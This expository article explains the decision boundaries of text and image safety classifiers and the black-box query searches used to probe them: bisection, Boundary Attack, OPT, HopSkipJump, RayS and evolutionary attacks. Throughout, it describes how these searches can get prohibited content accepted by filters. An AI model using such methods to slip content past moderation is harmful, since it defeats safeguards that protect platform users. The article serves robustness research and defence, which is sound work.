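# Black-box search near the decision boundary of text and image safety classifiers

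## What is a safety classifier's decision boundary, and what can an outsider see of it?

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that decides whether a content policy allows a text or image. Social platforms run these models on the posts and pictures people upload. Language model providers run them on users' messages and the model's replies. For an image generator, a filter can check the request, the finished picture, or both. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a Google filter for both generated pictures and pictures that users give to models that can interpret images.

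A safety classifier accepts some inputs and rejects others, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. The boundary results from the model's training and a threshold the operator chooses, and it seldom matches the written policy exactly. An outsider who can't see the model's workings can still learn something about the boundary by sending inputs, called queries, and noting the results. A series of queries that closes in on the boundary is a black-box search. Attackers use these searches to get prohibited content accepted, and researchers use them to test how robust a filter is.

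### From input to decision

Most classifiers calculate a number before they decide. Call the raw value z. It can be any number, and a larger z means stronger evidence of prohibited content. The logistic function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The classifier rejects the input if s reaches the threshold and accepts it otherwise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters of this form that Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. In the simplest of them, z is a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations, plus a constant.

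Filters built from language models also use the logistic function. The operator asks the model whether the content is safe and compares the raw values it assigns to two possible first words of the answer. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) defines the score as exp(z_unsafe) divided by the sum of exp(z_safe) and exp(z_unsafe). Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) gives the logistic function of z, where z = z_unsafe − z_safe. *ShieldGemma 2* does this for images with the words "Yes" and "No", and adds two constants, one that scales the difference and one that pulls every score slightly towards 0.5.

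Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that these scores are very often not probabilities, even though they look like them. Among inputs that score 0.8, the share that break the policy may be well above or below 80%.

Suppose a classifier has a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a raw value of 0, and three inputs have raw values of −3, 0.1 and 3. Someone then changes each input slightly, which happens to lower each raw value by 0.2.

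| Input | Raw value before | Score and decision before | Raw value after | Score and decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.05, accept | −3.2 | 0.04, accept |
| B | 0.1 | 0.52, reject | −0.1 | 0.48, accept |
| C | 3 | 0.95, reject | 2.8 | 0.94, reject |

The alteration had the same effect inside the model all three times, but only B crossed the decision boundary. Someone who sees only the decisions would conclude from A and C that the alteration does nothing, and would learn from B that it lowers the score.

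Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that away from an image classifier's boundary, small random changes keep producing the same answer, which doesn't help a search. Search procedures that use only the classifier's decisions therefore move an input to the boundary first and experiment there. Aithal and Li also argue that ordinary inputs rarely lie near the boundary, because a well-trained network classifies most of them with high confidence. They were writing about networks that sort digits and photographs into fixed classes. Content policies have more disputed cases, so a larger share of inputs probably lies near a safety filter's boundary.

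The boundary depends on both the model and the threshold. For a threshold t, it lies at the raw value ln(t / (1 − t)). Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the boundary from 0 to about 2.2. The classifier then accepts B both before and after the alteration, and C becomes the closest of the three to the boundary.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier rejects, and a false negative is a harmful input that it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it rejects. Raising the threshold makes the classifier reject fewer inputs, both harmful and harmless, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. The operator needs a model whose scores better separate harmful from harmless inputs to reduce both.

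According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems in early 2025, added layers of review in some cases and switched off systems that erred too often. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content. It does not separate the two, so the effect of the higher thresholds on prevalence is unknown.

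Error rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that in one quarter of 2025 the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91%, which means that about nine removals in a hundred were wrong. The figures are compatible because removals are a small part of all posts. Meta also estimates its false positive volume, which *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines as the number of non-violating items that its systems or reviewers removed.

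Harmful inputs are usually rare, so even a filter with a low false positive rate can reject more harmless inputs than harmful ones. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's users. In a million such prompts, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would reject about 10,000 harmless ones and catch at most 400 with self-harm content. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a similar example for email screening, where a rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts and a rate of 1.5% sends 750. The rate can easily shift by that much when an operator tunes the threshold on one dataset and applies it to another.

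Operators of large services therefore aim for very low false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial alongside live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier generation had refused. Some of those flags were surely correct, so false positives made up less than 0.05% of the traffic. That system covers a narrow set of dangers. *PGuard* (2026) reports that variants of its broader guard blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless text queries on average, and between 0.11% and 0.60% of harmless queries that combined text with other media. Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing which harmless inputs were tested.

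Where should the threshold go, then? Many developers leave it at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found this a poor choice for two widely used guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. Their F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that are correct with the share of harmful inputs caught, peaked at thresholds around 0.1. *Safety-Flag* (2026) treats the choice between moderation models as a matter of cost:

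R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of inputs that are harmful, FA the false positive rate, Miss the share of harmful inputs accepted, and λ the weight of a miss relative to a false positive. The formula can also compare two thresholds of one model. Suppose one input in twenty is harmful, a strict threshold gives 8% false positives and 10% misses, and a lenient one gives 2% and 30%. If both errors have equal weight, the lenient threshold is better, at 0.034 against 0.081. If a miss has ten times the weight, the strict threshold is better, at 0.126 against 0.169.

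This assumes the scores are spread out enough for a threshold to divide them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When its false positive rate was held to 1%, it caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as it did without that limit.

### What reaches the outsider

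The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker can send queries and see outputs but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights. The output a black-box attacker sees may include the score, which Li and colleagues call the soft-label setting, or only the decision, which is hard-label feedback.

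The difference is large for the three inputs above. Someone with white-box access can calculate directly which alterations lower the raw value. Someone who sees scores sees all three fall, with B's falling most because the logistic curve is steepest at 0.5. Someone with hard-label feedback sees the label change for one input and stay the same for the other two.

OpenAI's moderation service, an example of access with scores, returns a number from 0 to 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm. OpenAI's documentation, *Moderation*, gives the result for a frame from a war film: 0.86 for violence, which the model flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not. The service does not return the thresholds. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one participant asked OpenAI to publish them because developers could otherwise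 only guess at the cut-off. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that model upgrades may force them to recalibrate. An application built on the service can therefore have its own boundary, which cannot be read from the scores and may shift between versions.

Elsewhere, an outsider often sees less. Someone who uploads a picture learns only whether it stays up, and someone who writes to a chatbot gets either an answer or a refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates refusals by the system, which blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing, from refusals that the model itself writes. Only a system refusal is evidence about a filter's boundary, and an outsider can find it hard to tell the two apart.

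Many systems also have more than one threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a set-up in which a high score blocks the prompt at once, while a middling score lets it through and triggers a second check on the model's reply. In one configuration, the filter blocked at the input 698 of 720 prompts labelled harmful, along with 24 safe ones. In Anthropic's system, a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first classifier passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The overall flag rate was 0.05%, which implies that fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on were flagged. The decision a user sees does not show the threshold for further checks.

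### Crossing the boundary is not the same as causing harm

When a classifier rejects an input but accepts an altered version, the changed verdict alone doesn't show that the alteration evaded the filter. The original may have been a harmless history lesson blocked by mistake, in which case the change corrected an error. The alteration may also have removed whatever was objectionable. The evasion is successful only if the accepted content is as harmful as before, so anyone scoring an attack has to examine the content as well as the verdict.

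A search confined to the boundary would miss errors that lie far from it, where the classifier is confident. Markov and colleagues found that earlier versions of their model classed the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models were wrong while more than 90% confident, and some of the most accurate guards did badly on this test.

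For some inputs, the policy itself doesn't clearly separate safe from unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, trained pairs of models, one inclined to reject and one inclined to accept, and labelled the inputs on which they disagreed "controversial". The finished guard counts controversial inputs as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On the public test set ToxicChat, the largest version reached an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, but on Aegis, another public test set, it reached 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

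Developers also look for inputs near the boundary, because a doubtful example can add much more to a model's training than one it already classifies confidently and correctly. Markov and colleagues sent human labellers some user prompts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5. About 40% of the prompts selected this way contained undesired content, against 3.4% in a random sample. The high-scoring prompts must account for part of that gain, so the figure does not isolate the value of the doubtful ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists active learning, in which a model's scores guide the choice of what to label, among the methods used to produce the moderation model's training data.

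Google's team created borderline cases to train *ShieldGemma 2*. It generated descriptions of images that, according to a much larger model, the team's previous classifier had misclassified, and trained the new classifier on images made from those descriptions. Without these images, *ShieldGemma 2*'s F1 score fell by between two and three points on dangerous content and on violence, but did not fall on sexual content.

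Developers need the same kind of example to set a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the decision only for inputs that score between those two values, so a developer needs correctly labelled inputs from that range to measure how the change would affect the classifier's errors.

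## How can a search find the boundary from yes-or-no answers?

A spammer can open an email account, send test messages to it and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such queries it takes to get a message accepted with as little rewriting as possible. In their model the spammer starts with one message that the filter rejects and one that it accepts, and every change has a cost:

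cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − m₁| + a₂|x₂ − m₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − mₙ|

Here m is the message the spammer would most like to send and x is an altered version. The numbers x₁ to xₙ are the features the filter uses, such as how often each word occurs, and a₁ is the penalty for changing the first feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would carry a larger penalty for a spammer than removing most other words.

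Lowd and Meek proved their main results for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, as many spam filters did. If the features can take any value, a search can find an accepted message whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible, for any ε above zero. The number of queries grows polynomially, like a fixed power of the number of features, instead of doubling with each new one.

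The search turns the rejected message into the accepted one, one feature at a time. At some point the filter's answer must switch, and the feature changed at that point must have a nonzero weight. The search then measures how far each of the other features has to move to switch the answer, which reveals their relative weights. Since the cost and the filter's sum are both linear, the lowest-cost way past the filter is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

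That doesn't work when a feature records only whether a word is present, because changing one such feature may not be enough. Lowd and Meek proved a weaker result for these features. If all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tried this search on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Among the completed runs, the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum in more than half and never more than 50% above it. But 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other failed at the outset because the search never found a feature that switched the answer.

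Some classifiers have boundaries that no efficient search can find. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that accepts exactly two messages. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing, and the number of possible messages doubles with each added feature. An efficient search therefore has to assume something about the shape of the boundary, and the methods below differ mainly in what they assume.

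### Bisection

Take a rejected input and an accepted input at distance 1 from each other. Somewhere on the straight line between them the answer changes. A query halfway along shows which half contains a change, and a query in the middle of that half narrows it down again. Suppose the boundary is 0.3 from the rejected input:

| Query | Distance from the rejected input | Answer | The boundary lies between |
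|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | accept | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | reject | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | accept | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | accept | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| … | | | |
| 10 | 0.2998 | reject | 0.2998 and 0.3008 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1024 of its starting length and twenty shrink it to less than a millionth. The search needs log₂(starting length ÷ required precision) queries, rounded up, and no other method guarantees fewer.

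Bisection locates the boundary along only one line, and the boundary may be much closer to the original input elsewhere. Suppose inputs have two features, the rejected original is at (0, 0), and the classifier accepts everything whose first feature exceeds 0.3. The closest accepted inputs are just beyond (0.3, 0). A line from the original at 60 degrees to the first feature's axis meets the boundary at a distance of 0.3 / cos 60° = 0.6. More queries along that line will measure this distance more precisely but won't reduce it.

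A line can also cross the boundary several times. Suppose positions on the line run from 0 to 1, and the classifier rejects inputs below 0.3, accepts those between 0.3 and 0.4, rejects those between 0.4 and 0.7, and accepts the rest. The first query, at 0.5, gets a rejection, so bisection searches between 0.5 and 1. It converges on 0.7 and misses the crossings at 0.3 and 0.4.

### When one side of the boundary is convex

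A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier's accepted and rejected regions are both convex. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) assumed only that one of the two regions is convex, and used that to go from points found along single lines to the accepted input closest to the original overall.

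Suppose the rejected region is convex and the cost is Lowd and Meek's weighted sum. The inputs up to a given cost then form a diamond around the original. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the classifier rejects all the corners, convexity means that it rejects everything inside the diamond, so any accepted input must have a higher cost. If it accepts a corner, the search has found an accepted input at that cost. The search can therefore bisect on the cost. With 100 features, and initial upper and lower limits on the cost that differ by a factor of 1,000, it finds an accepted input whose cost is within 10% of the minimum in seven rounds of at most 200 queries each.

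Nelson and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer queries. Its query count grows in proportion to L + √L × D, where L is the number of rounds. They proved that, in the worst case, every method needs at least D queries and at least L. If the accepted region is the convex one, checking the diamond's corners is not enough, because the diamond can touch that region along a face. Their method for this case samples points at random, and its query count grows roughly as the fifth power of D, which is polynomial but impractical for inputs with as many features as a photograph.

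The way of measuring cost matters just as much. Under ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the inputs up to a given cost form a ball, which has no corners to check. Nelson and colleagues proved that when the rejected region is convex, any search for an accepted input within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest distance needs, in the worst case, at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

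queries. For 100 features and a margin of 10% this is more than 10³⁷, against the 1,400 that were enough for the weighted sum.

These searches don't map the whole boundary, which would take exponentially many queries for a general convex region. They assume the attacker can submit any combination of features, though Nelson and colleagues concede that a real query has to be an actual email. Images are easier to query this way because their features are pixel values, but there is no reason to expect the set of photographs that a deep neural network labels "cat" to be convex.

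### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which searches at random and offers no guarantees. It was the first effective search to use only the decisions of deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given a photograph that the network labels correctly, it looks for the most similar image that the network labels incorrectly. The boundary here lies between the correct label and all the others.

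The search starts with an image far from the original, typically random noise that the network mislabels, and moves towards the original. At each step it tries a small random change, which it keeps only if the network still mislabels the image and the image is now closer to the original.

Suppose "mislabelled" replaces "accepted" in the two-feature example, and the search has reached (0.31, 0.60), which is 0.675 from the original. It proposes (0.28, 0.55), which is closer (0.617) but across the boundary. The classifier labels this point correctly, so the search discards it. The search then proposes (0.35, 0.55), which is also closer (0.652) and still mislabelled, so it moves there. With enough such steps, the search moves down along the boundary towards (0.3, 0).

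At each step, the search moves the image sideways, keeping its distance from the original the same, and checks the label. If the image is still mislabelled, the search moves it a little towards the original and checks again. It adjusts the length of both moves as it goes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways moves should end on the mislabelled side. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving within the length of a move, and the search shortens its moves. If half or more do, it lengthens them. The inward moves shrink as the search approaches the original, and the search stops when their length is almost zero.

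Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those from attacks with full access to the network. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The figure was 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which use the network's gradients. The Boundary Attack used only the network's labels, but it needed a great many queries.

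The method assumes little more than that the boundary looks roughly flat at the scale of a small enough step, but it has no proof of convergence. The walk can get stuck where every small step gives a worse result, even though a mislabelled image closer to the original exists elsewhere.

### Measuring the distance in each direction

Most of the proposals that the Boundary Attack discards only help adjust its step size. Later attacks were designed to get more information from each answer. This is difficult because almost no small change to an input changes its label, so the label provides no gradient to guide the search.

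Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the label with a number that does have a slope. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the boundary in that direction. In the two-feature example, g is 0.6 at 60 degrees, 0.47 at 50 degrees and 0.3 at 0 degrees. A small turn usually changes g only slightly, even where the classifier's own output jumps. Their method, OPT, measures g by bisection, turns the direction slightly at random and measures again:

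slope estimate = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] × u

The vector u is the random turn, and β is a small number that sets its size. OPT averages several such estimates, adjusts θ to reduce g, and repeats. Since OPT needs only the classifier's labels, Cheng and colleagues could also use it on boosted decision trees, which have no gradients.

OPT came with the first convergence guarantee for a search of this kind. If g is smooth, the number of rounds needed to bring the average squared slope down to δ² is at most proportional to d/δ², where d is the number of pixel values. A slope near zero means that small turns no longer help, but it doesn't prove that the search has found the closest point on the boundary. OPT also uses many queries per round, because every value of g takes a full bisection. According to Li and colleagues, a later version called Sign-OPT saves queries by estimating only the sign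 of the slope. It uses one query to test each new direction at the old distance. If the image there is mislabelled, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

### Estimating a gradient from decisions

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses answers that the Boundary Attack discards to estimate the direction of the gradient. The search bisects until it is almost on the boundary, then tests a batch of small random perturbations around that point. It multiplies each perturbation by +1 if the network mislabels the result and by −1 if it doesn't, then averages them. The components that point into the mislabelled region add up, while the sideways components tend to cancel out, so the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient.

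In a two-dimensional example, the search tries four directions from the boundary point (0.3, 0.6). The answer is "mislabelled" for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and "correct" for (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). With the signs of the last two reversed, the four directions average to (0.7, 0), which is exactly at right angles to the boundary. Random directions would give this only approximately. The search then steps in that direction, say to (0.6, 0.6), and bisects back towards the original. It meets the boundary at (0.3, 0.3), which reduces the distance from the original from 0.67 to 0.42. Another round with a step of the same length reduces it to 0.34, close to the minimum of 0.3.

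HopSkipJump assumes that the labels come from a smooth score whose slope is nonzero at the boundary. Chen and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a search with the true gradient converges to a point where no small move helps. HopSkipJump has to estimate the gradient, and they also proved that the estimate's average direction approaches the true one as the perturbations shrink. These results make the method plausible but don't guarantee how well it works with a limited number of queries.

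In their experiments on ImageNet, its median Euclidean perturbation after 20,000 queries per image was less than a third of the Boundary Attack's and about a sixth of OPT's. Of the two older methods, OPT was ahead at 5,000 queries and the Boundary Attack at 20,000. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, also puts it ahead of both.

All these methods also need the classifier to give the same answer each time. A single wrong answer during bisection makes the search discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and later queries can't recover it. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a classifier that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of each image. HopSkipJump became unstable near the boundary until they made the bisection coarser. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

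### Searching over signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the boundary without estimating slopes. It measures a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel value, a common standard in this research. By that measure, changing every value by the same amount is no larger a perturbation than changing just one value by that amount. RayS therefore considers only perturbations that move every value up or down by the same amount, so it can represent each direction as a list of plus and minus signs.

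The search begins with all signs positive and finds the boundary by bisection. It then flips some signs and makes one query at the best distance so far. If the network labels that image correctly, RayS drops the new direction at once. If not, the boundary must be closer in that direction, and a bisection finds out how close. Take an image with three pixel values and a classifier that gets the label wrong once 3a − 2b + c exceeds 0.6, where a, b and c are the changes to the three values:

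| Signs tried | Distance queried | 3a − 2b + c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | bisection | 0.6 at a distance of 0.3 | best distance is 0.3 |
| − + + | 0.3 | −1.2 | correct label, dropped |
| + − + | 0.3 | 1.8 | mislabelled; bisection gives 0.1 |
| + − − | 0.1 | 0.4 | correct label, dropped |

Two of the three flips took one query each. On real images, RayS flips large blocks of signs first and smaller blocks later, because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the network in similar ways.

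With enough queries, the basic version ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. For a linear classifier such as this one, that is the best direction. If the boundary is curved, an improvement might require two flips at once, and the search would miss it. The quick check also assumes that a line from the original crosses the boundary only once. If the line passed through a thin band of mislabelled images closer to the original and then back into correctly labelled ones, RayS would drop the direction and miss the band.

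Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 queries per image and a maximum change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. HopSkipJump's low rate is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, who also attacked a 50-layer ResNet. In their test, half of HopSkipJump's perturbations were 0.017 or smaller after only 5,000 queries. The two teams used different images and possibly different settings. RayS may well be better by this measure, but the size of its lead is doubtful.

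More surprisingly, RayS can be stronger than an attack with full access to a network's gradients. One network trained to withstand attack kept 70.4% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but only 44.5% under RayS. Gradient attacks follow a substitute for the real goal, usually the training loss, so they can fail even when the boundary is close. RayS avoids this problem because it measures the distance to the boundary. On a network with conventional adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, the gradient attack was slightly stronger than RayS, as expected given its greater access.

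### Why high dimension makes the search costly

ImageNet networks commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/388 here. If the boundary is flat, a random line therefore meets it roughly 388 times further away than its closest point. Brendel and colleagues note that bisecting along a random line produces large, plainly visible changes for this kind of classifier.

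The same geometry weakens HopSkipJump's gradient estimate. When there are far fewer perturbations than d, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient grows only with the square root of the number of perturbations. For a flat boundary, the cosine is about 0.02 with 100 perturbations. Raising it to 0.5, which is still 60 degrees off, would take about 79,000. The perturbations must also shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the estimate accurate, so the preceding bisection must be more precise, but this adds few queries. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump converged fairly quickly on small images of handwritten digits but had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. They suspect that the number of dimensions and the smoothness of the boundary explain the difference.

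OPT's limit on the number of rounds grows in proportion to d, or to d² if g is continuous but not smooth. RayS chooses among 2ᵈ directions, and trying each sign once takes at least d queries. Both methods need many queries because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while the best direction consists of more than 150,000 numbers.

The searches succeed anyway because they can stop well before reaching the closest point, at any mislabelled image that people can't tell from the original. In photographs, smooth patterns spread over many pixels often change the label as effectively as scattered ones do, so several later methods searched only among smooth patterns. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) describes a perturbation with 972 adjustable numbers, which the method expands to a full-sized image. Searching in 972 dimensions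 raises the typical cosine from 1/388 to 1/31.

Shukla and colleagues' method also stops following the boundary. It fixes the maximum size of the perturbation in advance, then uses a statistical model to choose candidates to test one at a time until the label changes. They report success rates two to ten times those of earlier attacks, with at most 1,000 queries per image. But every answer before the first success is the same, so the model can do little more than steer the search away from what has already failed. If the only perturbations that work are outside the chosen patterns, the search can't find them. Methods that keep many candidates at once can also spread out a search.

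## What does keeping a population of candidates add?

A search that follows a single candidate, as the Boundary Attack does, can get stuck far from the closest part of the boundary. A population-based search keeps several candidates at once, varies them and retains the better ones. This lets it search more places, but it also has to test more inputs.

Most searches of this kind are evolutionary algorithms, which take their vocabulary from biology. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle these algorithms share. The search gives each candidate a fitness score and picks parents, favouring the fitter ones. It then creates new candidates, called offspring, through mutation, which changes one parent at random, and crossover, which combines parts of two. Selection decides which parents and offspring make up the next generation, and the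 cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the queries run out.

### A population of two

Suppose inputs have two features, x and y, and a classifier accepts an input if x + y is below 1. It rejects the original, at (0.9, 0.9), and the search looks for the closest accepted input. An accepted candidate's fitness therefore rises as its distance from the original falls. The population starts as (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4). The search makes one offspring by crossover, taking x from the second candidate and y from the first, and two by mutating the second candidate. It then keeps the best two of the five:

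| Candidate | Origin | Answer | Distance from the original | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | starting population | accept | 0.92 | dropped |
| (0.5, 0.4) | starting population | accept | 0.64 | kept |
| (0.5, 0.3) | crossover | accept | 0.72 | dropped |
| (0.55, 0.44) | mutation | accept | 0.58 | kept |
| (0.6, 0.5) | mutation | reject | 0.50 | dropped |

The best possible distance is 0.57, at a point next to (0.5, 0.5), so one generation has almost solved the problem. But the population didn't help, because with one straight boundary there is only one place to go. A search that had only (0.5, 0.4) and the same two mutations would have reached the same point without using queries on (0.2, 0.3) and the crossover.

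Now suppose the classifier also accepts every input with x above 1.2. The accepted input closest to the original is now just beyond (1.2, 0.9), at a distance of 0.3. Small changes to (0.5, 0.4) won't reach it, because a band of rejected inputs lies in between. A population that includes (1.5, 0.5) could reach it easily. But that candidate is 0.72 from the original, so a rule that keeps the two closest would drop it within one generation, leaving only (0.55, 0.44) and (0.5, 0.4), which are both on the wrong side of the band.

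Diversity matters because a population whose members are all close together adds little over a single candidate and uses more queries. Some algorithms preserve diversity by comparing each offspring with only one existing member. Others, known as quality-diversity methods, sort candidates into categories and keep the best in each.

Crossover can also fail when the parents are far apart. The classifier accepts both (0.5, 0.4) and (1.5, 0.5) but rejects their midpoint, (1, 0.45). *MoCo-EA* (2026) changed only the crossover step of a standard evolutionary attack on image classifiers. It took offspring from a curve between two perturbations, along which perturbations still fool the network, instead of mixing the two element by element. The search needed far fewer queries on two standard image collections, though it first had to optimise the curve.

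### Why yes-or-no answers leave candidates tied

Selection works only when candidates differ in fitness, and hard-label feedback often doesn't distinguish between them. In the first version of the example, the inputs (0.6, 0.5) and (0.85, 0.85) are both rejected, although the first is 0.07 from the boundary and the second is 0.49 from it. A score that rises with x + y would show that the first is more promising, but the label is "reject" for both. If the classifier rejects the whole starting population, all candidates have the same fitness and selection is random.

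Distance from the original can't usefully rank failed candidates, because the original also fails and would rank first at distance zero. Label-only searches therefore usually start from inputs that already get the desired answer. They rank those by distance, which takes no extra queries to calculate, and put every failure at the bottom. Near the boundary many offspring still fail, and selection can't favor the ones that came closest to working.

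### Differential evolution: the one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by using the classifier's probabilities. They wanted to know how often changing one pixel is enough to change the label. Each candidate was a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A 32-by-32-pixel image allows about 17 billion such changes, which is too many to try, but the search only has to find five numbers.

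Their method, differential evolution, makes each new candidate from three randomly chosen members of the population, a, b and c:

child = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

Su and colleagues made each child from three candidates with the standard formula, a + 0.5(b − c), and left out crossover. Their paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, apparently by mistake. If a, b and c change pixels in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child changes one in column 13. The differences between candidates are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it converges, so the steps become finer without a preset schedule. The search kept 400 candidates and made 400 children in each of up to 100 generations. Each child competed with only one existing member, which helped to keep the population varied.

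They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For each picture they ran nine searches, one for each wrong class, and counted the attack as successful if any search worked. The success rates ranged from 63.5% to 72.9% and averaged 68.4%. These pictures came from Kaggle's version of the test set, which includes blurred, clipped and otherwise altered copies. On correctly classified pictures from the standard test set, the rates ranged from 22.6% to 35.2%. Against AlexNet, an early network for the larger ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded on 16% of 150 images.

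The average search took between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on the three smaller networks and 25,600 on AlexNet. Each Kaggle picture got nine searches, so the 68.4% result probably required several times as many queries per picture as these averages.

Differential evolution succeeded on 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% of the Kaggle pictures, while random one-pixel changes succeeded on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6%. But Su and colleagues write in one passage that the random search made 100 attempts per picture, and in another that it had the same 80,000 evaluations as differential evolution. If it made only 100 attempts, it did remarkably well for so few, and we can infer little from the comparison about how the two methods would perform with the same number of evaluations.

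The method's success also depends on keeping the problem small. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) notes that the method's query count grows rapidly with the number of pixels it may change. *RLGPA* (2026) does not treat the one-pixel attack, which needs the classifier's probabilities, as a matched comparison for label-only searches.

### Covariance matrix adaptation

Differential evolution takes its steps from the population's own spread. Covariance matrix adaptation models that spread explicitly. The search keeps a central point and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature should vary and which features should vary together. In each generation it samples candidates around the centre, selects the best, moves the centre towards them and updates the matrix. In simplified form the update is

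new C = (1 − c) × C + c × (w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + w₂y₂y₂ᵀ + …)

where C is the matrix, y₁ is the step from the centre to the best candidate, w₁ is that candidate's weight, and c sets how fast the matrix changes. The full method also adds a running record of how the centre has moved.

Suppose a two-feature search starts with a circular cloud of candidates, whose variance is 1 in every direction. Its only selected candidate is one step away at (1, −1), and c is 0.5. The update raises the variance to 1.5 in the direction of that step and lowers it to 0.5 at right angles to it, so the next cloud is an ellipse. In the first toy example, the direction of the step runs parallel to the boundary, so more of the offspring would move along the boundary instead of across it.

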